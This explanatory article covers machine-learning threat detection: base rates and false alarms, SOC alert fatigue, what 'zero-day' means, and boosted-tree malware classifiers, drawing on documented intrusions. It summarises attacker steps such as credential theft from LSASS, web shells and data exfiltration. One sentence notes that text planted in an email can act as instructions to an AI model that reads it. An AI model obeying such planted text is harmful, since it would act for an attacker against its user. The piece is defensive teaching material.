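# Machine learning for cyber threat detection: what it can and cannot anticipate about new attacks

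## How attacks are detected and where machine learning comes in

Cyber threat detection means finding attacks on computers, networks and online accounts from the traces they leave. Machine learning is useful here because a large organisation's machines write millions of records a day, far more than its staff could read, and a model fitted to earlier records can score each new one in a fraction of a second. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) traces the idea of detecting attacks from such records to a 1980 technical report by James Anderson, who reasoned that an intruder using someone else's account would work at odd hours or pull unusual volumes of data, and that the computer's logs would show it.

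Security practitioners use "telemetry" to mean records such as files, process activity, network flows, logins, emails and logs. A detector is any program that reads telemetry and flags what looks like an attack. Some detectors learn from data, but many do not, and most organisations run both kinds.

### One intrusion and the traces it left

In *From OneNote to RansomNote* (2024), incident analysts at The DFIR Report reconstruct an intrusion that began in late February 2023 and ended 34 days later with stolen files and two encrypted servers. It started with an email, one of fewer than a thousand that the security firm Proofpoint observed over two days. The attached file, made for Microsoft's note-taking program OneNote, showed a blurred document with a large button marked "Open" that hid a script. At this stage the only telemetry is the mail system's log of who sent what to whom.

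After the recipient clicked, Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool that records activity on Windows machines, logged OneNote creating a script file with the tag Windows attaches to files from the internet. The script launched PowerShell, the Windows command language, which downloaded a file from an address ending in .gif and saved it under a name ending in .jpg. The file was a program library containing IcedID, malware that maintains access to a machine and loads other tools onto it. The script then ran the library with rundll32, a utility included with Windows. Each launch leaves a process-creation record with the command line and the program that started it, and the download leaves a record on the network.

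The IcedID malware immediately contacted its control server over an unencrypted web connection and created a scheduled task so that it would restart at each login. For the next 21 days it only checked in. It connected to one of its control servers about every ten minutes for 28 days. This traffic was encrypted, so a network sensor could log its timing and destination but much less of its content. On day 22, there was a burst of standard Windows commands that list a network's machines, administrators and links to other networks.

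On day 33, human attackers took over from the automated malware. IcedID launched Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks that criminals also use. A script installed AnyDesk, an ordinary remote-control program, and Windows logged the new service. The attackers took credentials from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins, and Sysmon recorded rundll32 opening LSASS and starting a thread inside it. They moved by remote desktop to a backup server and then to a file server, where they installed the file-transfer program FileZilla and sent data to an outside address for several hours. The transfer was visible in the network traffic, and the analysts matched it to fragments of FileZilla's settings on the server. The attackers deployed the ransomware the next day.

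Very little of this looks malicious. PowerShell, rundll32, remote desktop, AnyDesk and FileZilla all have legitimate users, and the person who opened the attachment was a domain administrator, whose job can involve listing machines and logging in to servers. Almost every record resembles a harmless one elsewhere in the logs. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Spearphishing Attachment across OS Platforms* (2025), an entry in the standard public catalogue of attackers' methods, therefore has defenders link a suspicious email, a saved file, an odd program launch and an outbound connection when they occur in that order within a set window of time.

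### Four ways to flag it

The simplest detectors look for an exact match to a signature, a fixed pattern that identifies a known attack. A signature is often a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its bytes) or a characteristic string in network traffic. One free signature recognises the cookie in IcedID's web requests, and it matched IcedID's first call to its control server. The DFIR Report also publishes hashes for the OneNote file and the disguised library so that others can search for them. Hash matches almost never raise false alarms, but an attacker can change a file's hash by changing one byte. Someone also has to catch and analyse an attack before a signature can be written for it.

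Analysts write behaviour rules by hand to detect attackers' methods, which change less often than their files. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) gives a typical example in Sigma, an open format for sharing such rules. The rule covers certutil, a Windows utility that attackers can use to disguise data before sending it out. It raises an alert when a new process has "-encode" in its command line and either its file name or the original name stored inside the file identifies it as certutil, so renaming the program does not prevent the alert. For the 2023 intrusion, public Sigma rules cover OneNote creating a suspicious file, the silent installation of AnyDesk and several of the network-listing commands.

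Legitimate software does these things too, so analysts add exclusions, clauses that make a rule ignore a particular program or account. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran tracked exclusions over nine years of the main public Sigma collection. Maintainers added them 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. They estimate that 86.7% were still in force after three years. Of the exclusions that name a file path, 64.1% would cover any unprivileged program with the right file name, which an attacker can choose freely. Hand-written rules are easy to read and fix, but the fixes tend to make them ignore more activity.

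A supervised classifier learns patterns from examples that people have labelled malicious or harmless. Training finds combinations of measurements that separate the two. Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, trained several classifiers on records of network connections, described by features such as duration, protocol and the number of bytes sent each way. Their best performer was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A classifier for files could in principle have flagged the disguised IcedID library without having its hash, provided the library resembled earlier malware in the training set. How different a file can be from earlier malware and still be recognised depends on what the training set contained.

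An anomaly detector needs no examples of attacks. It learns from ordinary activity alone and flags departures from it. In the 2023 case, it could have flagged a workstation that contacted an unfamiliar server every ten minutes for four weeks, or a file server that suddenly spent hours sending data to an address it had never contacted. Such behavior is unusual whatever tool the attacker uses, but it would also be unusual if it came from a newly bought backup service, and the detector can establish only that it is unusual. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the journal version of the 1999 paper, also raises the concern that an attacker might gradually accustom the system to illegitimate activity until it counts as normal.

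### Where learned detectors run

Security vendors build classifiers and anomaly detectors into products at four main points, each with its own telemetry. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on laptops and servers and monitors files and processes. Email filters scan messages before they reach the recipient. Network sensors monitor connections. Identity systems, which handle logins, record who signed in, from where, and how they proved their identity.

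For an intrusion like the one above, the endpoint is the richest of the four. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Initial Access via Spearphishing* ranks log sources by their value against this type of attack. It puts EDR alerts on suspicious child processes first, with a score of 27.4, and gives email gateway alerts 25.9. The reasoning is that filters matter for prevention, but once a user has run the file, the evidence is on the machine, in the record of which program started which.

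That ranking holds only for attacks that run a file, and attackers have been moving away from those. According to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), email phishing began just 6% of intrusions in 2025, as automated controls improved and attackers turned to telephone calls and stolen login sessions. The remaining phishing emails may not carry malware either. In a campaign that Microsoft (2026) described in May, the messages led to a genuine sign-in page, and the attackers relayed the traffic to capture the token that proves a user has already logged in. An endpoint classifier has no malicious file to score in such a case, and the evidence is in the identity system and the cloud service instead. In a set of intrusions that Microsoft (2026) has followed since May 2026, the evidence was unusual sign-ins, login methods that the attackers had added to the accounts, heavy use of the interface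 through which programs reach Microsoft's cloud data, and bulk downloads of files and email.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A learned detector usually gives each event a score, say between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. Somebody picks a threshold, and every event that scores above it becomes an alert. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless events.

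Three numbers describe a detector's results at a given threshold. The detection rate, called recall or the true-positive rate in machine learning, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be attacks, so it reflects how often the person reading the alerts finds a real one. The first two rates are calculated separately for attacks and harmless events, so neither changes if attacks become rarer. Precision combines both groups and depends heavily on how rare attacks are.

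To compare detectors without choosing a single threshold, researchers vary the threshold across all possible values and plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate. The result is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless event, with ties counting half. A detector that ranks every attack above every harmless event has an AUROC of 1, and one that scores at random has 0.5.

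### Why rare attacks swamp a good detector

Suppose an organisation records 10 million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 90 of the malicious events and 99,999 of the harmless ones. Its precision, the share of its 100,089 alerts that are real attacks, would be about 0.09%, or roughly one in 1,100.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Write b for the share of events that are malicious (the base rate), d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. Then

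precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is 0.00001, so the first term is tiny and precision depends mostly on the term containing f. Raising the detection rate d to 100% would lift precision only from 0.09% to 0.1%. For at least half of all alerts to be real, false alarms must not outnumber the 90 detections, so f must fall to 90 divided by 9,999,900. That is about 0.0009%, or one false alarm for every 111,000 harmless events.

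| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Real alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,999 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.0009% | about 90 | 90 | 50% |

This argument comes from Axelsson, who used a much smaller installation, with a few dozen users whose machines produce a million log records a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, and grouped the records in tens to get 100,000 events. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught a more plausible 70% of intrusions, the share would drop to 58%. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the lone security officer would face 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

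Axelsson admitted to guessing how many false alarms people would tolerate, since nobody had run the experiment in computer security. The nearest evidence, from operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. When Axelsson compared published test results with the requirement, the anomaly detectors missed it by at least a factor of ten. Some of the other systems came close, though the test data may have made them look better than they were.

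Those tests are more than 25 years old, and detectors have improved since, but precision still falls when attacks are rare. This is easy to miss in current work because attacks make up a far larger share of benchmark data than of real traffic. Hossain and colleagues trained a random forest that reached 96% precision on one standard collection of network records. The published figures imply that about 64% of those records were attacks and that the false-positive rate was about 6.7%. Even if the detector kept the same error rates on 10 million daily events that included 100 attacks, it would find 96 of the attacks and raise about 670,000 false alarms, so about one alert in 7,000 would be real.

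AUROC hides the problem in a different way. In the example, only the part of the ROC curve below a false-positive rate of 0.0009% matters, and it takes up 0.0009% of the graph's width. If two detectors have identical curves everywhere else, but one catches every attack in that region and the other catches none, their AUROCs differ by less than 0.00001. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 could therefore be usable or unusable in practice, so the detection rate at a stated, very low false-positive rate is a more useful figure.

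Changing what counts as an event can partly solve this. Axelsson treats that choice as an open problem, and notes that a thief on a stolen account would probably disturb many more than ten records. The more evidence a detector pools before it decides, the better its odds. Suppose three separate signs of intrusion each appear in 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless events, and an alert requires all three. If the signs are independent, the detection rate falls to 73%, but the false-positive rate falls to one in a million. The organisation in the example would then see about 73 real alerts and 10 false ones a day. Because an alert on any one of the commands that IcedID ran on day 22 would be too noisy, The DFIR Report recommends a similar approach, with an alert when more than three or four of them appear on the same machine within a short time.

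The multiplication is unreliable because it assumes the events are independent. An administrator who runs one network-listing command while fixing a fault is likely to run the next two as well, so innocent coincidences are far more common than the calculated one in a million. Pooling still helps, but each organisation has to measure how much on its own network.

### The people who read the alerts

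Alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates and responds to them. At one minute each, the 100,000 alerts in the example would take more than 200 people a full eight-hour shift.

That volume is realistic. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois, between 2018 and 2022. The nine-person team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and an automatic system has handled some of them only since 2020. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack. In most of the rest, the detector had worked as intended. At least 27% recorded genuine attempts that failed, and 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule correctly matched activity that had a legitimate explanation,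 such as outdated software the organisation had knowingly kept. Whether precision at this SOC was 0.01% or above 27% therefore depends on whether a failed attempt counts as an attack. These percentages will not apply directly to a company using learned detectors, because they come from a single site with an unusually open network and hand-written rules. But a classifier trained on such alerts has the same ambiguity in its labels.

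*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, still names the base rate as a primary cause of alert fatigue, the state in which analysts stop giving alerts proper attention. Language models now also read alerts and sort those that deserve a person's time from those that do not. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that do this work, reports for comparison that experienced analysts recognise about 85–90% of real incidents and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. Those are good figures for a person, but because of the base rate they can still leave many false alarms. An analyst who correctly dismissed three quarters of 100,000 false alarms would leave 25,000.

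Yang and colleagues also had the forensic reports on 11 successful attacks from the period their alerts covered. Four of these attacks could not be detected from the network alerts. Lowering a threshold or hiring more analysts would not have helped, because any evidence of those four was in telemetry that the network monitor did not collect.

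## What makes an attack new, and what it means to anticipate one

A vendor that promises protection against new attacks may mean virus files that nobody has seen before, or break-ins through software flaws that nobody knew existed. A detector can recognise most unfamiliar virus files and still be no help against attacks that use unknown flaws. People in the field use "zero-day" for both, so the term doesn't distinguish them.

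### What counts as a zero-day

Security staff call a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can abuse) a zero-day when someone exploits it before the product's maker knows of it or has a fix, because the maker has had zero days to respond. Definitions differ on when the zero-day period ends. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) ends it on the day the flaw becomes public. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the previous year's zero-days, counts any flaw that attackers exploited before a public fix existed.

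A wave of attacks in July 2025 was hard to place on either side of that boundary. Eye Security's *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025) describes how an alert at one customer led the security firm to more than 400 compromised servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The firm first called the attack a zero-day, then withdrew the word because Microsoft had patched the two flaws on 8 July, ten days before the alert. But Microsoft had also seen attackers using them on 7 July, which would make them zero-days by Google's definition. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports the view of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, that at least two groups exploited a related SharePoint flaw before its own patch came out. But Eye Security relays Microsoft's position that nobody had yet used that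 flaw when Microsoft announced it. None of this affected the alert, which concerned a suspicious chain of processes and a newly uploaded file.

Machine-learning researchers usually mean something else by "zero-day". *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a class of attack missing from the training data, as does *A Hierarchical IDS for Zero-Day Attack Detection* (2025). Under this definition, a ten-year-old attack is a zero-day for any model trained without it. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) also reserves the term for attack families absent from training, and notes that other researchers apply it to altered copies of known attacks. A high "zero-day detection rate" in a research paper may therefore involve no unknown flaw. "Unseen attack family" would be a clearer name for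 what most of these experiments test.

### Five ways an attack can be new

The least novel kind of new attack is a variant, a changed copy of a known attack. Attackers often repack malware, compressing or encrypting the file so that its bytes and hash change while the program inside stays the same. Bilge and Dumitras linked 3,597 different files to one flaw in how Windows handled shortcuts. A signature for one such file may miss the rest, but the unpacked code and what it does on the machine are still familiar.

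A new family or technique has less in common with earlier attacks. Zaro points out that an altered copy stays close to its original in the measurements a detector reads, while a new family may be far from any earlier attack. Even so, attackers still have to send instructions to the machines they control, collect passwords, or get data out. How new a family is also depends on how researchers group attacks. In *Jev-IDS* (2026), an attack counts as novel if its specific type appears in the test data but not in the training data. By that definition, 300 of the 1,126 attack records are novel, but they all belong to four broad categories, such as probing a network or flooding it with traffic. Zaro uses a stricter test that leaves whole families out of the training data. But the six families include both denial of service (flooding a target until it fails) and its distributed form, where the flood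 comes from many machines, so a detector that has never seen distributed floods has still trained on ordinary ones.

An attack that exploits a new vulnerability may be new only in how it gets in. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in 2021. If an attacker got a certain kind of text into a log, the library looked up a remote address and could load and run code from it. The flaw had been in affected systems for more than eight years. The text that triggered it was unfamiliar, but the result, an attacker's code running on someone else's server, was among the oldest in the field. The underlying mistakes also tend to be old. Charrier and colleagues attributed about 35% of the 90 zero-days they counted in 2025 to errors in handling memory, and found that missing input checks were common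 among the flaws in security and networking products.

Attackers can also target a new place. Charrier and colleagues describe malicious images aimed at a Samsung phone service that supplies AI features to other apps and periodically scans the phone's pictures. A picture downloaded through WhatsApp would reach the service, and a memory error in its image-reading code gave the attackers access to every stored photo and video. This type of memory error is familiar, but a background AI service was an unfamiliar way in. An AI assistant that reads a user's email is a new place in a stronger sense, because text planted in a message can act as an instruction to it.

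A detector may collect no telemetry from the new place an attack targets. Endpoint software does not run on most network edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, and Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 zero-days in such devices in 2025 is too low for that reason. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* describes a backdoor called BRICKSTORM that stayed on network devices for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so the record of how it got in had gone by the time anyone found it.

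The last kind of novelty is speed or scale. In 2022, the group that first broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand its access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. By 2025, the median time had fallen to 22 seconds, according to *M-Trends 2026*. Even if every step of an attack is familiar and the alert is correct, the response can come too late if a person has to read the alert first. The IcedID infection of 2023 left far more time to respond, because it spent three weeks checking in with its server. If the organisation in the base-rate example faced 10,000 attacks a day instead of 100, its detector's precision would rise from 0.09% to about 8%. Each alert would be more likely to be real, but the staff would have 9,000 real ones to deal with each day.

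### Do zero-days behave in new ways?

Researchers who test detectors on unseen attack families often assume that real zero-days would resemble those families. Jibunoh and colleagues checked this assumption against 42 recorded incidents from a four-year period, which they collected from public sources such as the US National Vulnerability Database and security firms' reports. For each incident, they noted the flaw, its root cause and how the attacker got in, then judged what was new about it. They then examined 380 records from Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for vulnerabilities, and 892 from the website ZERO-DAY.cz, which go back to 2006. They used ChatGPT to sort these records by type of flaw and checked every label by hand.

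They found that documented zero-days exploit undisclosed flaws but do not necessarily involve new behaviour after the exploit. Memory corruption accounted for 268 of the 380 Project Zero records. They therefore argue that detectors of unusual behaviour are "by definition not trained to detect zero-day attacks", and they would put more effort into finding vulnerabilities.

Part of this finding follows from how the collections work. Both include only flaws that someone exploited before disclosure, so every zero-day in them necessarily involved an undisclosed flaw. They also record the type of flaw and the dates, but hardly anything about what the attackers did once inside. The evidence about behaviour therefore comes almost entirely from the 42 incidents, which the researchers classified themselves. Their conclusion is still plausible, and it fits Google's review, which found that attackers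 in 2025, as in earlier years, used zero-days mainly to run code remotely and then to gain higher privileges.

This argument is weaker for anomaly detection, because behaviour seen in earlier attacks can still be unusual on the machine that a detector monitors.

The 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange, a mail server, show how attackers can exploit undisclosed flaws and still use familiar tools. *Detection and Response to Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Bromiley, DiGiamo et al., 2021) describes what the security firm Mandiant saw at a client from January, before Microsoft disclosed the flaws on 2 March. Attackers had placed a web shell on an Exchange server, a small script that lets an outsider control the server through ordinary web requests. Web shells are common, but part of Exchange's own messaging service had written this one to disk. In a later case, Exchange's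 web process started a Windows command prompt, which wrote a copy of the China Chopper web shell. According to Secureworks, another security firm, attackers have used China Chopper since at least 2013 and endpoint software detects it fairly easily. Secureworks found it on the Exchange servers of about a dozen clients on 1 March, the day before the disclosure, and had seen similar activity at a smaller number in February.

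Network traffic also exposed the attackers. *Microsoft Exchange server*, a notice from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes how the security firm Volexity noticed two customers' Exchange servers sending large amounts of data to addresses with no link to their legitimate users. Volexity traced the exploit back to 3 January. In 2022, as SecurityWeek reported, the same firm investigated odd activity from a customer's Sophos firewall and found a backdoor on it and signs of exploitation dating back to 5 March.

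So the familiarity that Jibunoh and colleagues document is partly good news for detection. Rules and classifiers already cover many of the steps that follow an exploit, and an anomaly detector can flag those steps where they are unusual. For example, a mail server rarely needs to open a command prompt, so doing so is suspicious whichever flaw the attacker used. But these cases show only that the traces existed. Analysts and hand-written detections did much of the detecting, and the accounts do not give the number of false alarms a learned detector would have raised.

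Jibunoh and colleagues have a stronger case where an exploit has no conspicuous aftermath. They cite Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read a server's memory, and the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, all of which can leak secrets while activity looks statistically normal. The SharePoint attack of 2025 came close to this. Eye Security notes that attackers could run their code entirely in memory without writing a file. The file they did write returned the server's cryptographic keys in answer to a simple web request and accepted no commands. An attacker with those keys could sign requests that the server would accept even after its owner installed the patch. Endpoint software caught the attack on the customer because the attackers had launched PowerShell from the web server, a step that a more careful group might have skipped.

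Detecting an attack by its aftermath also means detecting it late. Mandiant's client had a web shell on one server in January and a second, more capable one on another server about twenty days later. The Exchange and Sophos cases are on record because someone noticed them, so they are a poor guide to how often similar attacks go unnoticed.

### How long zero-days stay hidden

The best-known attempt to measure unnoticed zero-day attacks is a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitras, who worked at the antivirus company Symantec. They started with flaws that were already public, identified the malicious files that exploited them, and searched the download histories of 11 million Windows machines for the earliest appearance of each file. If a file had appeared before the flaw became public, the flaw had been a zero-day.

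They found 18 such flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011, including 11 not previously known to have been zero-days. Attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a median of eight months and a range from 19 days to 30 months. These are lower bounds, since the download histories begin only in February 2008 and some attacks may have started earlier.

Eighteen flaws is a small sample, and the method missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's own analysts had reported in the same years. It could not detect attacks through web pages or exploits hidden in documents, and it tended to miss malware that changed its bytes with every copy. The 312-day figure also comes from machines whose antivirus relied heavily on signatures, so it does not show how long the attacks would have evaded a detector of unusual behaviour. Fifteen of the 18 flaws were used in attacks on fewer than 1,000 of the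 11 million machines, and Bilge and Dumitras propose treating a file's rarity as a warning sign, which could help catch such attacks sooner. Obscure but legitimate programs are also rare, so rarity would have to be one sign among several.

Jibunoh and colleagues contrast the 312 days with a much shorter "zero-day window", which has a mean of 34.2 days and a median of nine, and take the difference as evidence that detectors mostly notice odd behaviour after disclosure. But Bilge and Dumitras measured the time from the first attack to disclosure, while the shorter window runs from disclosure to the patch. A flaw could stay secret for two years and be patched nine days after disclosure, which would be consistent with both sets of numbers.

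### Three meanings of "anticipate"

The most modest claim is that a detector can recognise an attack without an earlier example of it. Strictly speaking, this takes no foresight because the attack has already begun, but it can still prevent the damage if the alert comes before the attackers finish and a person or program acts on it.

Forecasts of which flaws attackers will exploit mostly start from lists of known flaws, so that an organisation with thousands of patches to install can begin with the most dangerous. Organisations used to have some time to do this. Bilge and Dumitras studied flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 that malware eventually exploited, and found that 42% were attacked within 30 days of disclosure and the rest later. Google estimated that the mean time from patch to exploitation was 63 days in 2018 and minus seven days by 2025, so attacks now come a week before the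 patch on average. Ranking published flaws cannot help against attacks that come before publication, but a coarser forecast might. Charrier and colleagues found that 48% of the zero-days of 2025 were in business software and equipment, and that state-backed espionage groups favoured security appliances and other edge devices. Those findings could help an organisation decide where to add monitoring, though they do not identify the flaw.

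Jibunoh and colleagues recommend finding weaknesses before attackers do, and they point to AI models that have already found decades-old flaws. Defenders could have found Log4Shell at any time in the eight years before it was disclosed. Attackers can search for flaws too. Charrier and colleagues suspect that the spies behind BRICKSTORM stole technology companies' source code to look for new flaws in it.

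A good result in one of these senses is weak evidence of a good result in the others. Detection and false-positive rates measure only recognition. A forecast should be judged by which attacks follow, and a flaw-finding tool by how many flaws get fixed before anyone exploits them. The table shows what is new in each of four difficult cases and what each sense of "anticipate" could offer.

| Case | What is new | Recognise at first sight | Forecast the target | Find the weakness first |
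|---|---|---|---|---|
| A repacked virus | A variant | Good chance, from the unpacked code or its behaviour | Easy in general, since copies follow a successful attack | Helps only if the virus relies on a flaw |
| A known break-in method through an unknown flaw | A vulnerability | Possible, from the steps after entry | Likely products, but not the flaw | Prevents the attack if the fix arrives in time |
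| A thief with a valid password | Nothing | Only if the thief uses the account differently from its owner | Accounts whose passwords have leaked | Means finding the leaked password, not a software flaw |
| A malicious update signed by a trusted supplier | The place of attack, and often the malware | Hard until the program does something odd | Hard, beyond listing the most attractive suppliers | Largely up to the supplier |

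An attack that uses a stolen password is new in none of the five ways, yet it is among the hardest to catch. Each login is valid, and each program is one the account's owner might use. According to SecurityWeek's summary of *M-Trends 2026*, stolen credentials were the way in for 9% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025. SecurityWeek puts their share of cloud intrusions at 16%. The main hope is still James Anderson's 1980 idea of watching for unusual use, but it fails against a thief who works office hours and takes little.

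Malicious signed updates are also hard to fit into these definitions. In the SUNBURST attack of 2020, customers of the software company SolarWinds installed a backdoor that came in an official update. Jibunoh and colleagues classify such attacks as zero-days that come through a supplier's build or distribution system. Yet the customer's copy need not contain a flaw in the ordinary sense, since the program does what the person who tampered with it intended. Because the digital signature is genuine, the file comes from the expected address, and the customer already trusts it, a detector has to rely on what the program does after installation, such as connecting to an address that no earlier version had contacted.

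## Classifiers trained on known attacks

Products advertised as stopping malware "never seen before" often rely on a supervised classifier that scores files. Security firms rarely publish these classifiers. The best public account of how to build one comes from the EMBER datasets, which the security firm Endgame began in 2018 to let researchers compare methods on the same data.

### Building one from labelled files

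The first version, *EMBER* (2018), covers 1.1 million Windows programs. The latest, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), covers 3.2 million files in six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. The files come from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products, and all were first uploaded there between September 2023 and December 2024.

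The labels come from those antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues rechecked each file at least 90 days after its first upload. They labelled a file malicious if five or more unrelated products flagged it and harmless if none did, and discarded the rest. A classifier trained this way learns to predict whether antivirus products will eventually flag a file. The discarded files, which may well be the hardest to classify, never appear in the test.

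A program then turns each file into 2,568 numbers, called features, without running it. *RawMal-TF* (2025) lists the main groups for Windows programs. Some features come from the headers, which tell Windows how to load the program, and others count how often each byte value occurs. Others give the size of each section of the file and its entropy, a measure of randomness that is close to its maximum in compressed or encrypted data. Still others record which Windows functions the program imports and whether it contains text such as web addresses or file paths. The 2024 version adds details of the digital signature and 88 features for errors in reading the file, because packed or altered malware often has a malformed structure.

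The classifier itself is a set of boosted decision trees. A decision tree asks a few yes-or-no questions about the features and ends in a number. Boosting adds trees one at a time, and fits each new tree to the errors that remain. A file's error is its label (1 for malicious, 0 for harmless) minus the probability that the trees so far assign to it. If x stands for the file's features, the running total after m trees is

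F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + η × h_m(x)

where h_m is the new tree and η is a small constant that keeps any one tree from counting too much. The final total F becomes a probability through 1 / (1 + e^(−F)), so a total of 0 means 0.5. Joyce and colleagues used 500 trees with 64 end points each, and required at least 100 training files at every end point. This stops a tree from memorising a single file and forces it to find something that many files share.

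Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier on the first 52 weeks of files and tested it on the last 12. At the threshold where 1% of harmless files raise an alarm, it flagged 94.48% of the malicious ones. The test set had 303,000 files of each kind, so the classifier missed about 17,000 malicious files and raised about 3,000 false alarms. At that threshold, an organisation that meets 10,000 unfamiliar harmless files a day would get 100 false alarms a day. Joyce and colleagues note that many uses need a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

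### Why a changed copy still scores high

A much smaller classifier, with three invented trees, is enough to show what happens to a variant.

- Tree 1 asks whether the file imports the Windows function that writes into another program's memory. If it does, the tree adds 1.2. If not, it adds 0.9 when some section has an entropy above 7.2 (the maximum is 8) and subtracts 0.8 otherwise.
- Tree 2 asks whether the file has a valid digital signature, and subtracts 1.5 if so. An unsigned file gets 0.7 if it imports fewer than ten functions and 0.2 if it imports more.
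- Tree 3 adds 0.6 if the file names the registry key that starts programs at login, and subtracts 0.3 if it doesn't.

Suppose the alert threshold is 0.7.

| File | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | +1.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Recompiled copy | +1.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Repacked copy | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.3 | 1.3 | 0.79 |
| Signed remote-control program | −0.8 | −1.5 | −0.3 | −2.6 | 0.07 |

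The malware's author changes the address of the control server and recompiles the program. A signature for the old file would miss the new copy, but the decision trees would classify both the same way because the features they test have not changed.

The classifier also detects the repacked copy, but without its best evidence, because packing has hidden the imports and the registry key inside a compressed block. The copy still scores 0.79 because the block has high entropy and the import list left outside it has only a handful of functions. An unsigned game installer that someone had compressed to save space would follow the same branches and get the same score. In effect, the trees have detected the packing, and whether that is good enough depends on how much harmless packed software the organisation uses.

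The last row could be AnyDesk, the remote-control program that the attackers installed in the 2023 intrusion. It scores 0.07 because it is an ordinary program, and no usable threshold would flag it.

### Blocking a file at first sight

Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) is the most detailed public account of a classifier stopping new files, though it describes the company's own product. At 12:46 a.m. on 3 February 2018, a new copy of Emotet, a family of banking malware, reached a Windows 7 computer in North Carolina. Windows Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, first ran the file in an emulator, a simulated computer in which a packed program can unpack itself harmlessly. A model of 20 boosted trees then rated the file as probably malicious based on its sequence of processor instructions.

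The computer then sent a description of the file to Microsoft's servers, where about 30 larger models run in parallel. At least nine of them classed it as malware, and the servers sent Defender a command to block it. Less than a minute after the first encounter, Microsoft had a full copy of the file, which its neural networks identified as an Emotet variant. In the next half hour the campaign targeted more than 1,000 other potential victims, and according to Microsoft, Defender protected all of them.

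Microsoft chose to publicise this case, and it does not report how many outbreaks Defender missed or how many harmless files it blocked. The success is also limited, because Emotet was a known family and the models had earlier copies to learn from. The same account mentions Bad Rabbit, ransomware that was new when it struck. The real-time models could not classify it conclusively, and protection began 14 minutes after the first encounter, which was fast but too late for anyone attacked in between.

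A month after the Emotet outbreak, Microsoft made a similar claim about Dofoil, malware that tried to install coin-mining software on nearly 500,000 computers in 12 hours. According to Windows Central's *Windows Defender halted 'massive' malware campaign this week, Microsoft says*, Microsoft's models began blocking it within milliseconds of the first flag. Corrons, a researcher at a rival firm, objected in SecurityWeek that Microsoft did not know how the malware had reached those machines. Defender had noticed a program in the wrong folder, so the computers were already infected.

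Comparable evidence from the last two years mostly concerns whole products. In May and June 2026, the German testing laboratory AV-TEST (2026) tested products on Windows 11 against 224 samples of "0-day malware attacks", its term for new malware, which does not necessarily exploit unknown flaws. The industry average was a block rate of about 99.9%. The products could use all their protection layers, so the result does not show how well the classifier works alone. The sample is also small, so a product that blocked all 224 could still miss up to about 1.3% of such attacks, at the 95% confidence level.

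In August 2025, Microsoft announced a different kind of system called Project Ire, an AI agent that takes a program apart to work out what it does. GeekWire's *Microsoft's new AI reverse-engineers malware autonomously, marking a shift in cybersecurity* reports the company's figures that 98% of the files the agent called malicious were malicious, and that it wrongly flagged 2% of safe files. Neither figure measures how many malicious files it missed.

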